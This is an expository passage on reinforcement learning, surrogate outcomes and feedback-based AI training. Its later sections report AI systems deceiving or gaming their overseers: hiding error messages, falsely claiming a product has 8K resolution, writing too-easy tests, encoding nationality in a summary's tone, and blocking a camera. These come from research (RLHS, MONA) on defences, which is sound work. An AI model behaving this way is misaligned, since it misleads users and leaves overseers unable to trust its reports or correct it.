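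The operator can also use a policy's values to improve it. A worn machine stops just as often after a hard day as after a gentle one, so the operator should run worn machines hard for the extra reward. This change raises the value of a worn machine to 6.0 and of a sound one to 16.1. Running a sound machine gently is still better than running it hard, now by 0.7, and no further change would improve the policy.

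### Learning the numbers one day at a time

An operator without the handbook can't solve these equations, but he can estimate the values by *temporal-difference learning*, the family of methods that includes TD(0). At the end of each step he makes a small correction to the value of the state he has just left:

V(s) ← V(s) + α × [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is the reward he received, s′ is the state he reached, and α is the *learning rate*, a small number such as 0.1. The sum r + γV(s′) is a new estimate of the value of state s, made one day later using that day's actual results. If α is 0.1, the update moves the old estimate a tenth of the way towards the new one.

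Suppose the operator's estimates have reached 15.3 for sound and 3.0 for worn. If a sound machine stays sound after a gentle day, the fresh estimate is 1 + 0.95 × 15.3, or about 15.5, and the stored value rises by about 0.02. If the machine wears, the fresh estimate is 3.8, and the stored value falls by about 1.15. Wear follows one gentle day in fifty, so 49 small rises balance each large fall. If wear were more common, the falls would outweigh the rises and the estimate would decrease. The stored value therefore depends on the 2% chance of wear, although the operator never estimated that chance.

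Once he has a good estimate of a worn machine's long-run value, he can also learn from each new case of wear on the day it happens, without waiting for a stoppage.

All this requires him to see the wear. If sound and worn machines look alike, he must give the same value to every machine whose light is on. Suppose he learns that value by running new machines gently until they stop. The machine is worn on one running day in sixteen, and the value for "running" settles at about 14.7, which is nearly right for a sound machine but almost five times too high for a worn one. He would also prefer hard running, as did the Q-learning program that was given only the light. Hard running looks better by exactly 1 at any discount factor, but for a sound machine it is worse by 1.1. More experience would make the 14.7 more precise without correcting these errors.

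Memory helps here if he can get the two values from someone who could inspect the machines. If he remembers that the machine was sound yesterday and that he ran it hard, he can weight the values by how likely he thinks each condition is now: 0.8 × 15.3 + 0.2 × 3.0 = 12.8.

### Assigning credit across a delay

*Reinforcement Learning Problem*, another section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes the *credit assignment problem* of determining which action was responsible for a reward or punishment. In one example, an owner comes home to a mess and scolds the dog, which has to work out which of its actions that day the owner means. Often a combination of actions in the right circumstances is responsible, rather than any single action.

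The textbook also describes a game in which damage is much like the machine's wear. An agent collects prizes on a grid of 25 squares, where monsters sometimes appear. The first monster to catch the agent damages it but takes no points. If another catches it while it is damaged, it loses 10 points, the value of one prize. One square is a repair station. The agent sees the full state, but only as one of 250 unlabelled possibilities, and nobody tells it what damage is. Visiting the repair station seems pointless until the agent has learned that some states tend to come before losses, and it has to discover this by chance while looking for prizes.

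Temporal-difference learning can be slow to connect a loss with its cause. Suppose ten states in a row lead to a loss, and every estimate starts at zero. The first pass through them changes only the value of the last state. The second pass also changes the value of the state before it, and the first state's value doesn't change until the tenth pass. With a learning rate of 0.1, that first change is at most a ten-billionth of the loss.

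The operator could avoid this by recording the total discounted reward that each machine earns and averaging the totals. A stoppage then immediately affects the estimate for every earlier action, but so does everything else that happened between the action and the stoppage. The totals for sound machines have a standard deviation of 4.9 after a gentle first day and 6.3 after a hard one, while the difference he is looking for is 1.1. He would need about 200 machines in each group for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. Many learning methods compromise by correcting the estimates for all recently visited states at once, with smaller corrections for states visited earlier.

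If the operator can see wear, he can split the delay between a hard day and its eventual effect into two parts and learn about each separately. He first learns how often a hard day wears a machine, which takes one day per trial. He also learns how much a worn machine is worth, and he can use any worn machine for this, no matter who wore it out. Wear then acts as a surrogate, an early measurement used in place of a late outcome.

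### Storing visits instead of value

A single value for each state combines what will happen with how much someone cares about it. If the factory sold its machine to the school for mechanics, which wants worn machines, the operator's values would be useless, even though the machine would wear as before.

Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, proposed storing something more reusable. His starting point was that an agent should treat two states as similar if similar states follow them. The *successor representation* M(s, s′) is the expected number of visits to state s′ from state s on, under a given policy, with later visits discounted. If rewards depend only on the state, the value is

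V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

With a discount factor of 0.95 and gentle running after the first day, the expected visits are:

| Start | Sound | Worn | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, gentle first day | 14.5 | 0.8 | 4.7 |
| Sound, hard first day | 12.0 | 1.2 | 6.8 |
| Worn | 0 | 3.0 | 17.0 |

Each row adds up to 20, the discounted number of days in an unlimited future. The owner, who earns 1 for each gentle day of running, adds the first two columns and gets 15.3 for the first row. For the second row he gets 13.2, plus the extra 1 he earns on the hard day. A school that gains 1 for each day it has a worn machine uses only the second column and prefers the hard day, by 1.2 to 0.8. The school can work this out without any new experience of the machine.

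Dayan showed that temporal-difference methods can learn such a table. After each step, the agent adjusts its estimate of the expected visits from the old state towards one visit to that state plus γ times the expected visits from the new state. The table still depends on the policy. If the operator began to run the machine hard every day, the 14.5 in the first row would become 4.2, and he would have to learn the row again. The table also omits when the visits happen, so he can't tell from it whether to expect a stoppage next week or next month.

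A table works for three states but not for a robot whose joints can be at any angle. Janner, Mordatch and Levine (2020), in *Generative Temporal Difference Learning for Infinite-Horizon Prediction*, replaced the table with a *γ-model*, a neural network that produces examples of future states. The network learns to predict the state in which the process would end if it stopped with probability 1 − γ at each step. It trains on single recorded steps from a state s to the next state s′. The target for the prediction from s is s′ itself with probability 1 − γ, and otherwise a state that the network currently predicts from s′. Averaging the rewards of many predicted states and dividing by 1 − γ gives the long-run value.

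With γ at 0.99, a model that predicts one step at a time needs a rollout of 299 steps to cover 95% of the discounted future, while a γ-model needs a single prediction. Errors still build up, but during training, when the network learns from its own imperfect predictions, rather than when the agent uses it. Janner and colleagues consider this trade-off inescapable. For simulated control tasks, they gave the model a shorter horizon, with a γ of 0.8, and added a separately learned value for the future beyond that horizon. This method learned twice as fast as soft actor-critic, an established method that uses no model, and performed as well in the end.

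Later models could predict further ahead. *Temporal Difference Flows* (Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier models of this kind struggled to predict accurately beyond 20 to 50 steps. The networks it introduces turn random noise into a predicted state by moving it gradually along a learned path. When such a network learns from its own predictions, it can copy only the end of the path or also the directions along it. Copying the directions makes training less noisy, and the further ahead the network predicts, the more this helps.

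Farebrother and colleagues tested this at an effective horizon of 100 steps on simulated mazes and walking robots, using 10 million recorded steps. Copying the directions reduced the squared error in predicted values to about a tenth, on average, across the four types of environment. For a two-legged walker, the error was 28, compared with 225 for the simpler version and more than 2,400 for two older kinds of network. They then used the predictions to choose among 256 policies at every step. This improved performance by about 30% over the single policy they started with, whereas choosing by that policy's original value estimates made performance worse on average. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026) builds on their method.

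The planner achieved impressive average reward, but it estimated each policy's value from only 128 predicted states, so it could miss rare disasters, just as a limited number of rollouts can.

### States from which nothing helps

An agent can also learn values for the narrower purpose of recognising when a bad outcome has become certain. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) defines a *dead-end* as a state from which a bad outcome will follow with probability one, whatever anyone does. The outcome may still be some way off.

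Every machine in the example eventually stops, so every state would be a dead-end. Suppose instead that each morning, starting tomorrow, there is a 10% chance that a buyer takes away a sound machine, and that nobody buys worn ones. A worn machine is then in a dead-end, though its light may stay on for days. If the operator always runs a sound machine gently, it has a 17% chance of stopping before anyone buys it. Running it hard today and gently afterwards raises that chance to 32%.

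Fatemi and colleagues find dead-ends by learning two sets of values without discounting, so a death counts in full however late it comes. In the first set, the only reward is −1 when a patient dies. The best achievable value after giving treatment a in state s, Q_D(s, a), is then the negative of the lowest probability of death that later treatment could achieve. A state is a dead-end if Q_D is −1 for every treatment. In the second set, the only reward is +1 when a patient recovers, so the best achievable value is the highest achievable probability of recovery. The second set serves as a check on the first.

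They also prove that a treatment policy π meets a safety condition if

π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

For example, if a treatment leaves at least an 80% chance of death even with the best care afterwards, doctors should choose it at most 20% of the time. The condition is weak when risks are moderate. It would let the operator run a sound machine hard on 68% of days, though this nearly doubles the risk of a stoppage.

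Fatemi and colleagues applied the method to the records of 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, of whom 1,881 died. For each four-hour period, the records included 44 measurements and the treatment given, which was one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. One period's measurements don't fully reveal a patient's condition, so a neural network first estimated each patient's present state from their history, and the method then judged that estimate.

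Because the learned values contain errors, Fatemi and colleagues didn't require a value of −1 to raise a red flag on a patient's state. They raised one when the median value across the 25 treatments implied at least a 25% chance of death or at most a 75% chance of recovery, depending on the network. They tested the flags on 282 patients who died and 2,660 who survived, none of whom were in the training data.

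Twenty-four hours before death, the method flagged more than 12% of the treatments given to patients who died, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. Up to 48 hours before death, it placed 2.7% of these patients in a dead-end, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. If the 48-hour rates held for all the test patients, the method would have flagged only about eight who died, along with about five who survived. Lasting flags were more informative. Of the patients who died, 32.6% stayed on a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of the survivors.

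For 151 patients with enough data before and after their first flag, the estimated values began to fall four to eight hours before the flag. Doctors sharply increased fluids and blood-pressure drugs at about the same time. The method also rated other treatments as safer than the ones the doctors chose. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that the treatments may have helped push some patients into dead-ends. But doctors may equally have increased treatment because they saw the patients getting worse, which is the same problem as in the factory log. Fatemi and colleagues reply that survivors and non-survivors had similar values and severity scores before treatment increased. This makes a difference between the groups less likely, but it doesn't rule out an unobserved confounder.

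Records of past care can't show that a patient had reached a dead-end, where no treatment could prevent death, because they contain only the treatments that doctors gave. Even if every flagged patient died, this would show only that the flag predicts death under the usual care. The records also count a patient as dead from the last entry before an expected death, including patients who asked to stop treatment or whose life support was disconnected. For them, that decision may have made death certain. Fatemi and colleagues didn't test the method on another hospital's data or ask clinicians to judge its advice. They warn against reading a red flag as a true dead-end or using it to refuse treatment.

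### Harm that an agent can't afford to sample

Fatemi and colleagues could learn about deaths because hospitals had recorded so many. An agent that learns only from its own trials can't collect such data about a harm that ends the trials. The operator can learn what wear costs by wearing out a few machines, but he can't learn what wrecks the building this way, because the first wreck would end the trials.

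Kosoy (2019) gives a minimal example in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*. In one world, action a earns 1 at every step, while action b leads to a state that earns nothing forever, which Kosoy calls a *trap*. In another world, the two actions are swapped. Whatever method an agent uses, if it doesn't know which world it is in, then in at least one of them it has at least a 1/2 chance of entering the trap on its first step. It learns from that step which world it is in, but the information is useless if it is already in the trap.

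Most mathematical guarantees for learning agents avoid this difficulty by assuming there are no traps or the agent can start again after each attempt. Without either assumption, routine exploration is dangerous. If an agent picks an action at random on 1% of steps, and one of its ten actions is fatal, it has a 37% chance of surviving a thousand steps and less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of surviving ten thousand.

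Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that a cleverer way of exploring can't solve this if the agent must be *asymptotically optimal*. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, its expected reward eventually approaches the best still available to it. Even an agent in a trap can meet this standard, by doing as well as anyone could from inside the trap. Yet under one assumption about the true environment, an asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability one, end up either destroyed or unable to reach any situation in which it could be destroyed. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent with normal powers in the real world can nearly always find a way to destroy itself.

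The proof first shows that the agent must keep trying everything. It assumes that the real environment offers no way to get nearly the highest reward forever, since an agent that had found one could stop exploring. Suppose the agent has tried some course of action a hundred times and never does so again, despite having endless opportunities. In some possible environment that has looked exactly like the real one so far, the 101st try would bring the highest possible reward forever. The agent's guarantee covers that environment too, so it can't give up. The same argument applies after any number of tries. If one of these courses of action has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows.

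The theorem does not establish when the destruction would happen, and it applies only to agents that must eventually do well in every computable environment. I think this makes it mainly an argument against that requirement. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent which maximises its expected reward, given its beliefs, may stop exploring when the likely gain no longer justifies the reward it would give up. In their example, one action always earns ½ and another may start to earn 1 at some unknown time. After a failed try at step 100, the agent is 99% sure that the second action will never earn 1. It is right to stop trying that action, although it may then never discover that its belief was wrong.

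An agent can also get the missing knowledge from someone who already has it. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose the action. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to defer. They prove that in the long run Mentee gets at least as much reward as the mentor would and almost never needs to defer, even if the mentor is far from optimal. The guarantee covers reward rather than safety, and it requires the mentor's true policy to be among those Mentee considers possible. Exploration is only as safe as the mentor, and the rest of the time Mentee acts on its own beliefs. Cohen and colleagues note that a mentor may avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because they are complex and unfamiliar, without being able to recognise them as dangerous.

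Kosoy's agent is more cautious about its actions. It starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both how the environment works and how an advisor behaves. It picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again. It takes an action only if, under every hypothesis it still considers plausible, the advisor might take that action in the current state. Otherwise, it lets the advisor choose and learns from the result.

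This works because Kosoy assumes that the advisor never takes an action that destroys long-run value, and that in every state it has at least some minimum probability of taking the best long-run action. If a control panel has two unmarked dials, one of which would wreck the building, a newcomer who sees such an advisor turn the left dial learns that it is safe without risking the building. The advisor can otherwise be quite poor, since one that chooses at random among safe actions would qualify.

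Under these assumptions, Kosoy proves limits on how much reward the agent loses compared with the best possible policy and on how many times it has to ask. As a share of the total, the limit on the loss shrinks in proportion to the fourth root of 1 − γ, so making the effective horizon sixteen times longer halves it and roughly doubles the limit on requests. The proof covers only environments with finitely many states that the agent can see, and the true environment must be among the agent's hypotheses. Both limits also grow quickly with the number of hypotheses, so they are of little use for an agent with many hypotheses unless its horizon is enormous.

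The assumption that the advisor never destroys long-run value is hardest to meet when harm builds slowly. An experienced operator knows which dial would wreck the building, but he may not know that running the machine hard is cracking the foundations next door. If he sometimes runs it hard, Kosoy's agent will conclude that this is safe and do it without asking. The assumption can also fail when a disaster is already approaching. If each day of delay brings a small chance of permanent loss, an advisor who hesitates destroys long-run value, and the guarantee no longer applies.

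## Judging late outcomes from early measurements

Many judgements have to be made before the consequences are known. A regulator has to decide on a drug before anyone knows how long its users will live, and a factory manager may have to choose between two ways of running his machines weeks before any of them stops working. Both usually rely on an early measurement as a surrogate for the later outcome.

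For the machine, wear is a very good surrogate. Suppose the manager wants to know how much a hard first day, followed by gentle running, raises the chance that a machine has stopped by day ten. He runs one group of sound machines hard for a day and another gently, then inspects them all the next morning. He knows from old records that a machine that is worn by then has a 96% chance of stopping by day ten, while a sound one has an 11% chance. Wear is 18 percentage points more common in the group that ran hard, so the hard day raises the chance of stopping by 0.18 × (96 − 11), or 15.3 percentage points.

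Waiting ten days would give the same answer on average but require more machines. For the expected difference to be twice its standard error, he would need about 22 machines in each group if he counts wear after one day and about 53 if he counts stoppages on day ten. To detect the much smaller effect on day 101 by counting stoppages, he would need about 1,350.

### The surrogate condition

Medical researchers have often justified a surrogate by its correlation with the outcome they care about. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, asked for more. By his definition, a test of whether treatments differ in their effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on the true outcome. He turned this into a condition that researchers can check:

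Pr(late outcome | early measurement, action) = Pr(late outcome | early measurement)

Once we know the early measurement (the surrogate), learning which action someone took should not change our prediction of the late outcome. Prentice applied this condition to the rate of deaths (or other outcomes) at each moment, given everything measured up to then. The surrogate must also help predict the outcome, because otherwise an action could change the surrogate without affecting the outcome. Molenberghs et al. (2002) note that the condition is hard to verify, and that it is equivalent to Prentice's definition of a surrogate only when the surrogate and the outcome each have two possible values.

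The condition is the Markov property applied to a measurement. If the measurement reveals the full state, and later actions don't depend on the first one, the Markov property guarantees the condition. The inspection for wear is an example. The control panel's light doesn't meet the condition because it omits part of the state. On the morning after the first day, the light is on for every machine, but those that ran hard have a 28.0% chance of stopping by day ten, compared with 12.7% for the others, so the action still helps to predict the outcome.

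*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) splits the condition for using an early measurement as a surrogate for a late outcome into two requirements. All of the action's effect on the late outcome must pass through the early measurement, and no unobserved factor may influence both the measurement and the outcome.

Whether a measurement meets the condition depends on which actions are being compared. Prentice suggests that blood pressure readings may be a surrogate for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but are unlikely to be when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, smoking records might be enough to compare educational programmes against lung cancer, but they would miss the effect of a drug that prevents cancer in people who keep smoking.

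Breast cancer screening shows how hard the condition is to meet. Suppose researchers want to count diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of waiting for deaths. Their definition of "advanced" must be broad enough that women without the diagnosis have almost no risk of dying of breast cancer. It must also be narrow enough that women with the diagnosis have the same risk of dying whether or not they were screened. Prentice points out that broadening the definition to meet the first requirement makes the second harder to meet.

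Researchers can test the condition on data that include both the early measurement and the late outcome, but by then they know the late effects of the treatments in that data. The surrogate saves time only in later comparisons, and statistics alone can't establish that these are similar enough to the earlier ones. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about the idea. He cited the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, which produced important differences in blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol between its two groups but not the expected difference in deaths from heart disease. He suggested that the benefit of reducing a risk factor may take a long time to appear and may never fully make up for the earlier years of high risk. If so, the risk factors left out part of the state, the damage already done.

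### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Some people have extra, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing these beats prevents sudden death. Its researchers selected only patients whose irregular beats the drugs could suppress, then randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. The drugs worked by the early measurement, which was suppression of the irregular beats.

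NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, which the researchers had stopped giving because too many patients were dying. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). This is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010), 90% of the treated patients were alive after one year, compared with 95% of those on placebo.

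If the surrogate condition had held, patients with the same record of heartbeats would have had the same death rate with or without a drug. The drugs must therefore have affected survival in a way the record did not capture. Most of the extra deaths were from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, and the researchers could not explain why. Other early signs would not have given much warning either, because nonfatal problems such as fainting, heart failure and further heart attacks were about equally common in both groups.

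A factory could make the same mistake by judging an oil additive by how quietly its machines run. Suppose worn machines rattle, so quiet machines last longer in the old records. If the additive stops the rattling but weakens the shaft, the treated machines will run more quietly but fail sooner. The factory can't learn this from the old records, because none of those machines had the additive.

### Combining several early measurements

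Adding measurements can make the surrogate condition more plausible, because together they may capture more of the state. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang used this idea in the *surrogate index*, which they applied to early employment data to predict a job-training programme's effects over nine years.

The method combines an experiment whose late outcomes are still unknown with older records that contain both early measurements and late outcomes. The older records provide the index:

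μ(s, x) = the average late outcome of people with early measurements s and background x

Here x stands for facts from before the treatment, such as age. In a randomised experiment, the estimated long-run effect is the average index of treated people minus the average index of untreated people. The manager's 96% and 11% are values of such an index, with wear as the only early measurement.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the method. The first is that no unrecorded factor influences both who gets the treatment and how they fare. Randomisation ensures this. The second is that the surrogate condition holds. The third, *comparability*, is that early measurements and background predict the late outcome in the same way in the older records as in the experiment.

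Comparability can fail even if the early measurement is perfect. Suppose the manager's records come from a factory that runs its machines hard every day. There, a machine that is sound after the first day has a 68% chance of stopping by day ten, instead of 11%. The index would then estimate the effect of a hard first day at about 5 percentage points, a third of the true effect under gentle running.

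An unobserved factor can be just as misleading. Suppose half the customers of a subscription service are keen. Of the keen ones, 80% use the service daily and 90% renew. Of the others, 20% use it daily and 30% renew. Within each group, daily use has no effect on renewal. The company can't observe who is keen. It sees only that 78% of daily users renew, compared with 42% of other customers. If reminders raise daily use from 50% to 70% of customers, the index predicts 7.2 points more renewals, but the true effect is zero. If the reminders also annoy people, renewals will fall while the index rises. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* calls this outcome, in which engagement rises and retention falls, an instance of the *surrogate paradox*.

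The index has nevertheless done fairly well in practice. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compared it with direct measurements made after two months in 200 experiments at Netflix. The two agreed about 95% of the time on whether an effect was statistically significant. But agreement would have been about 79% even if the index had always predicted no significant effect, because that share of the direct measurements showed none.

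If Netflix had adopted every change for which the index showed a significant benefit, the two-month measurements would have supported 79% of those decisions. The company would have adopted 65% of the changes that those measurements favoured. Some of the disagreement may come from noise in the two-month measurements rather than from errors in the index. But two months is a short time, so these experiments provide little evidence about slower effects.

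In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), which covers a longer period, early data were useful for predicting the long run but were a poor goal in themselves. After the first month, the effects estimated with the index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. But a targeting policy based directly on the first one to six months of revenue did not detectably improve on the company's existing policy.

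Companies often use a simpler method, the "autosurrogate" described in *Evaluating for the long term* (2026). It uses the early effect on a metric, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor, as an estimate of the long-run effect on that metric. No single factor would work for the machine, because the same effect on day two leads to very different effects on day ten, depending on how the operator runs the machine afterwards.

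### Ratings from evaluators who see only part of what happened

AI developers have a similar problem when they train systems on people's judgements. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, evaluators compare a system's answers, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. The evaluators' preference is an early measurement of how much good an answer will do. Unlike a heartbeat, it depends on what the evaluators believe, which the system can influence through what it says or leaves out. Training may then reward the system for doing so.

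Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse evaluators who can't see everything the system did. They describe the evaluator by a belief B(s | o), the probability he gives to each sequence of states s after seeing the observations o. If R(s) is the true worth of a sequence, his rating is in effect

Σ B(s | o) R(s)

The system therefore earns more by producing observations that the evaluator associates with good sequences, whatever really happened.

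In one example, an agent installs software and the evaluator reads the log. The agent can hide error messages, so an empty log may conceal an error. Suppose an error is worth −5, an empty log with no hidden error is worth 0, and the evaluator thinks that an empty log conceals an error 20% of the time. The evaluator then rates a visible error −5 and an empty log −1. Hiding an error therefore improves the agent's rating unless the evaluator is certain that every empty log conceals one. The evaluator's suspicion also lowers the rating of agents that left an empty log for innocent reasons.

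The evaluator has the same problem as the operator in case 3, but it is harder because someone else controls what he sees. For example, if a manager pays his operators according to what the light shows, they have a reason to rewire it.

### Showing evaluators a simulated outcome

An evaluator who has read an entire answer can still misjudge its consequences. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, study this problem in chatbots that give advice, where the benefit or harm comes later, when the user acts on the advice. Lang and colleagues focused instead on what happened during the interaction.

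In one example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and wants the cheapest one. Only the chatbot can see the shop's data. Two sets have 8K, and the cheaper costs $1,438. A third costs $1,010, but the data don't include its resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that the $1,010 set had 8K, and the customer bought it and had good reason to be pleased at that moment.

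Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways of valuing such a conversation. Both use the person's utility over the N steps after it ends, defined as the discounted sum of rewards given the person's real preferences. The *foresight value* is the utility expected under the person's own beliefs about the world at the end of the conversation. The *hindsight value* replaces those beliefs with the predictions of a world model that wasn't given the conversation. The conversation affects what the person does next in both cases, but it affects the estimate of how well that will turn out only in the foresight value.

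Suppose the right television is worth 1 to the customer and the wrong one −1. If the chatbot makes her 95% sure that the $1,010 set has 8K, the foresight value of buying it is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. If the set doesn't have 8K, a world model that includes this fact gives a hindsight value of −1. Persuading her more firmly would raise the foresight value but not the hindsight value.

The training method, *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation* (RLHS), works as follows:

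1. The chatbot advises a simulated user, who has preferences that the chatbot doesn't know.
2. The user makes a decision, such as which item to buy.
3. A world model simulates the result, for instance whether the item meets the user's requirement.
4. An evaluator rates the service, knowing both the conversation and the result.
5. Training makes answers with better ratings more likely.

The evaluator learns only some of the results under *partial hindsight*, as a real customer would, and all of them under *oracle hindsight*.

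The simulation has to run long enough to include the consequences that matter. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after N steps changes the estimated difference between two policies by at most γᴺ⁺¹ times the largest possible difference. With γ at 0.99, that limit is still about 90% of the largest possible difference after ten steps, so their method suits a purchase that disappoints next week better than damage that builds up over years. Errors in the world model can also accumulate over long periods.

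They tested it on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each task, the chatbot knew the price and eight features of three options. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played both the evaluator and the world model. In the shopping task, the score for true utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for an item that lacked the required feature. For a suitable item, it was the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid. For Llama-2-7B, the average results, with ratings on a scale from −1 to 1, were:

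| Training method | Feedback | Rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | partial hindsight, chatbot's own model as simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

PPO and DPO are two standard ways to train a language model on preferences. With immediate feedback, customers gave nearly perfect ratings to advice that left them worse off than if they had bought nothing. The third row shows that even a weaker simulator helped a great deal. The simulator's errors make the feedback less accurate, but the chatbot can't make them worse by what it says to the customer.

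Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate feedback and the other with partial hindsight. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could then return the item.

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
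| Rating after the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' customers differed by about 0.8 standard deviations in both true utility and the later rating, which is a large difference, but their first ratings were almost identical. An immediate rating therefore fails Prentice's condition badly in this study, because customers who were equally satisfied at first had different prospects depending on which chatbot had advised them.

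The consequences in these tests were unusually simple. Each depended on whether an item had a listed feature, and participants didn't have to live with a bad purchase. In training, a language model replaced human evaluators. Liang and colleagues found that the model matched the majority's preference in all ten scenarios they tried, though that is a small sample.

An evaluator with partial hindsight can also miss that a better option existed. In one conversation, a customer wanted a cheap dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight recommended one for $950 and claimed that it was the only suitable option, although another with adjustable racks cost $770. The recommended dishwasher did what the customer wanted, so seeing the result of the purchase would not reveal the loss. To judge the advice, the evaluator would have to know about the cheaper dishwasher and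 compare the two.

### Short-sighted agents with far-sighted approval

Showing evaluators what happened creates a different risk if the system can influence the results they see. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) therefore proposes nearly the opposite approach. It addresses *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. It focuses on hacks that take several steps, where an early action sets up a later reward and may look harmless by itself.

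Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the later rewards that follow it, which is how a system learns such plans. *Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*, or MONA, removes that credit. In state s, the agent chooses the action a with the highest

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the future. The agent is short-sighted by design, as in case 4. Because the overseer judges the future effects, the agent doesn't need to know the transition probabilities, which fits the theorem of Richens and colleagues on next-step goals.

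The factory manager could pay an operator the day's earnings, which are 1 for a gentle day and 2 for a hard one, plus the discounted value of the machine's future under gentle running. An operator who thinks only of tonight's pay then compares the long-run values worked out earlier, 15.3 and 14.2, and runs the sound machine gently.

He will also run worn machines hard, so he does better than the manager's own policy of running every machine gently. Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that if approval equals the value of the future under an expert's policy, the resulting agent does at least as well as the expert in every state. If approval equals the value under the best possible policy, the agent is optimal.

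They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same rewards for both methods:

- **Writing tests and code.** A language model wrote tests for a program, then the program itself. It earned a reward for valid and correct tests and a larger one for code that passed them, but nobody checked whether the tests covered the whole problem. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were too easy. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better.
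- **Loan applications.** A model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten version. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this model's performance fell sharply, but that of the MONA model did not.
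- **Boxes and a camera.** In a gridworld, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it saw a box go in. An agent that planned far ahead blocked the camera and collected the reward for two boxes, but the MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped.

In the loan environment, the researchers also tested approval that depends on results. They based approval on the decisions of a second, frozen model that read the first model's summary. The first model learned to steer the second through the summary's tone, and nationality affected decisions again. In general, Farquhar and colleagues expect safety to decline as approval depends more on outcomes. Safety is greatest when an overseer only predicts whether a step will help. If the overseer waits for the real outcome and rewards the agent accordingly, MONA is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

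They therefore argue that hindsight feedback like Liang and colleagues' will be less safe for very capable systems. But the two sets of experiments are compatible. A shopping chatbot can't change whether a television has 8K resolution, so showing evaluators the result corrects their beliefs. The loan model could change what the frozen model decided, so it could exploit approval based on that decision. Which method is better seems to depend on whether the greater danger is that the overseer predicts badly or that the agent manipulates the results.

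MONA limits performance because the agent won't learn a strategy whose value the overseer can't see, even if it is excellent. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37 in AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, which top players at first thought was a blunder. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes they thought developers could still detect and correct. The method also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as code that contains the expected answers to the tests, or flattery that wins approval at once.

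A more basic objection is that MONA works only as well as the overseer can foresee consequences. If the manager sees only the light and gives the same approval after a hard day as after a gentle one, the operator will compare 2 with 1 and run a sound machine hard. Farquhar and colleagues can reply that their method doesn't rely on the overseer to detect a harmful plan, since the agent gains nothing from setting up a reward that arrives later. That answers the worry about deliberate schemes, but the overseer, like Kosoy's advisor, may still allow damage that nobody has noticed.

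Foresight can still be useful when it is inaccurate. In the gridworld, Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the approval. Even with a lot of noise, they could find a planning horizon long enough for the agent to do the task well but too short for it to learn to block the camera. Random noise is a mild test, though, because it has no consistent direction, whereas an overseer who doesn't know about a slow harm makes the same mistake every time.

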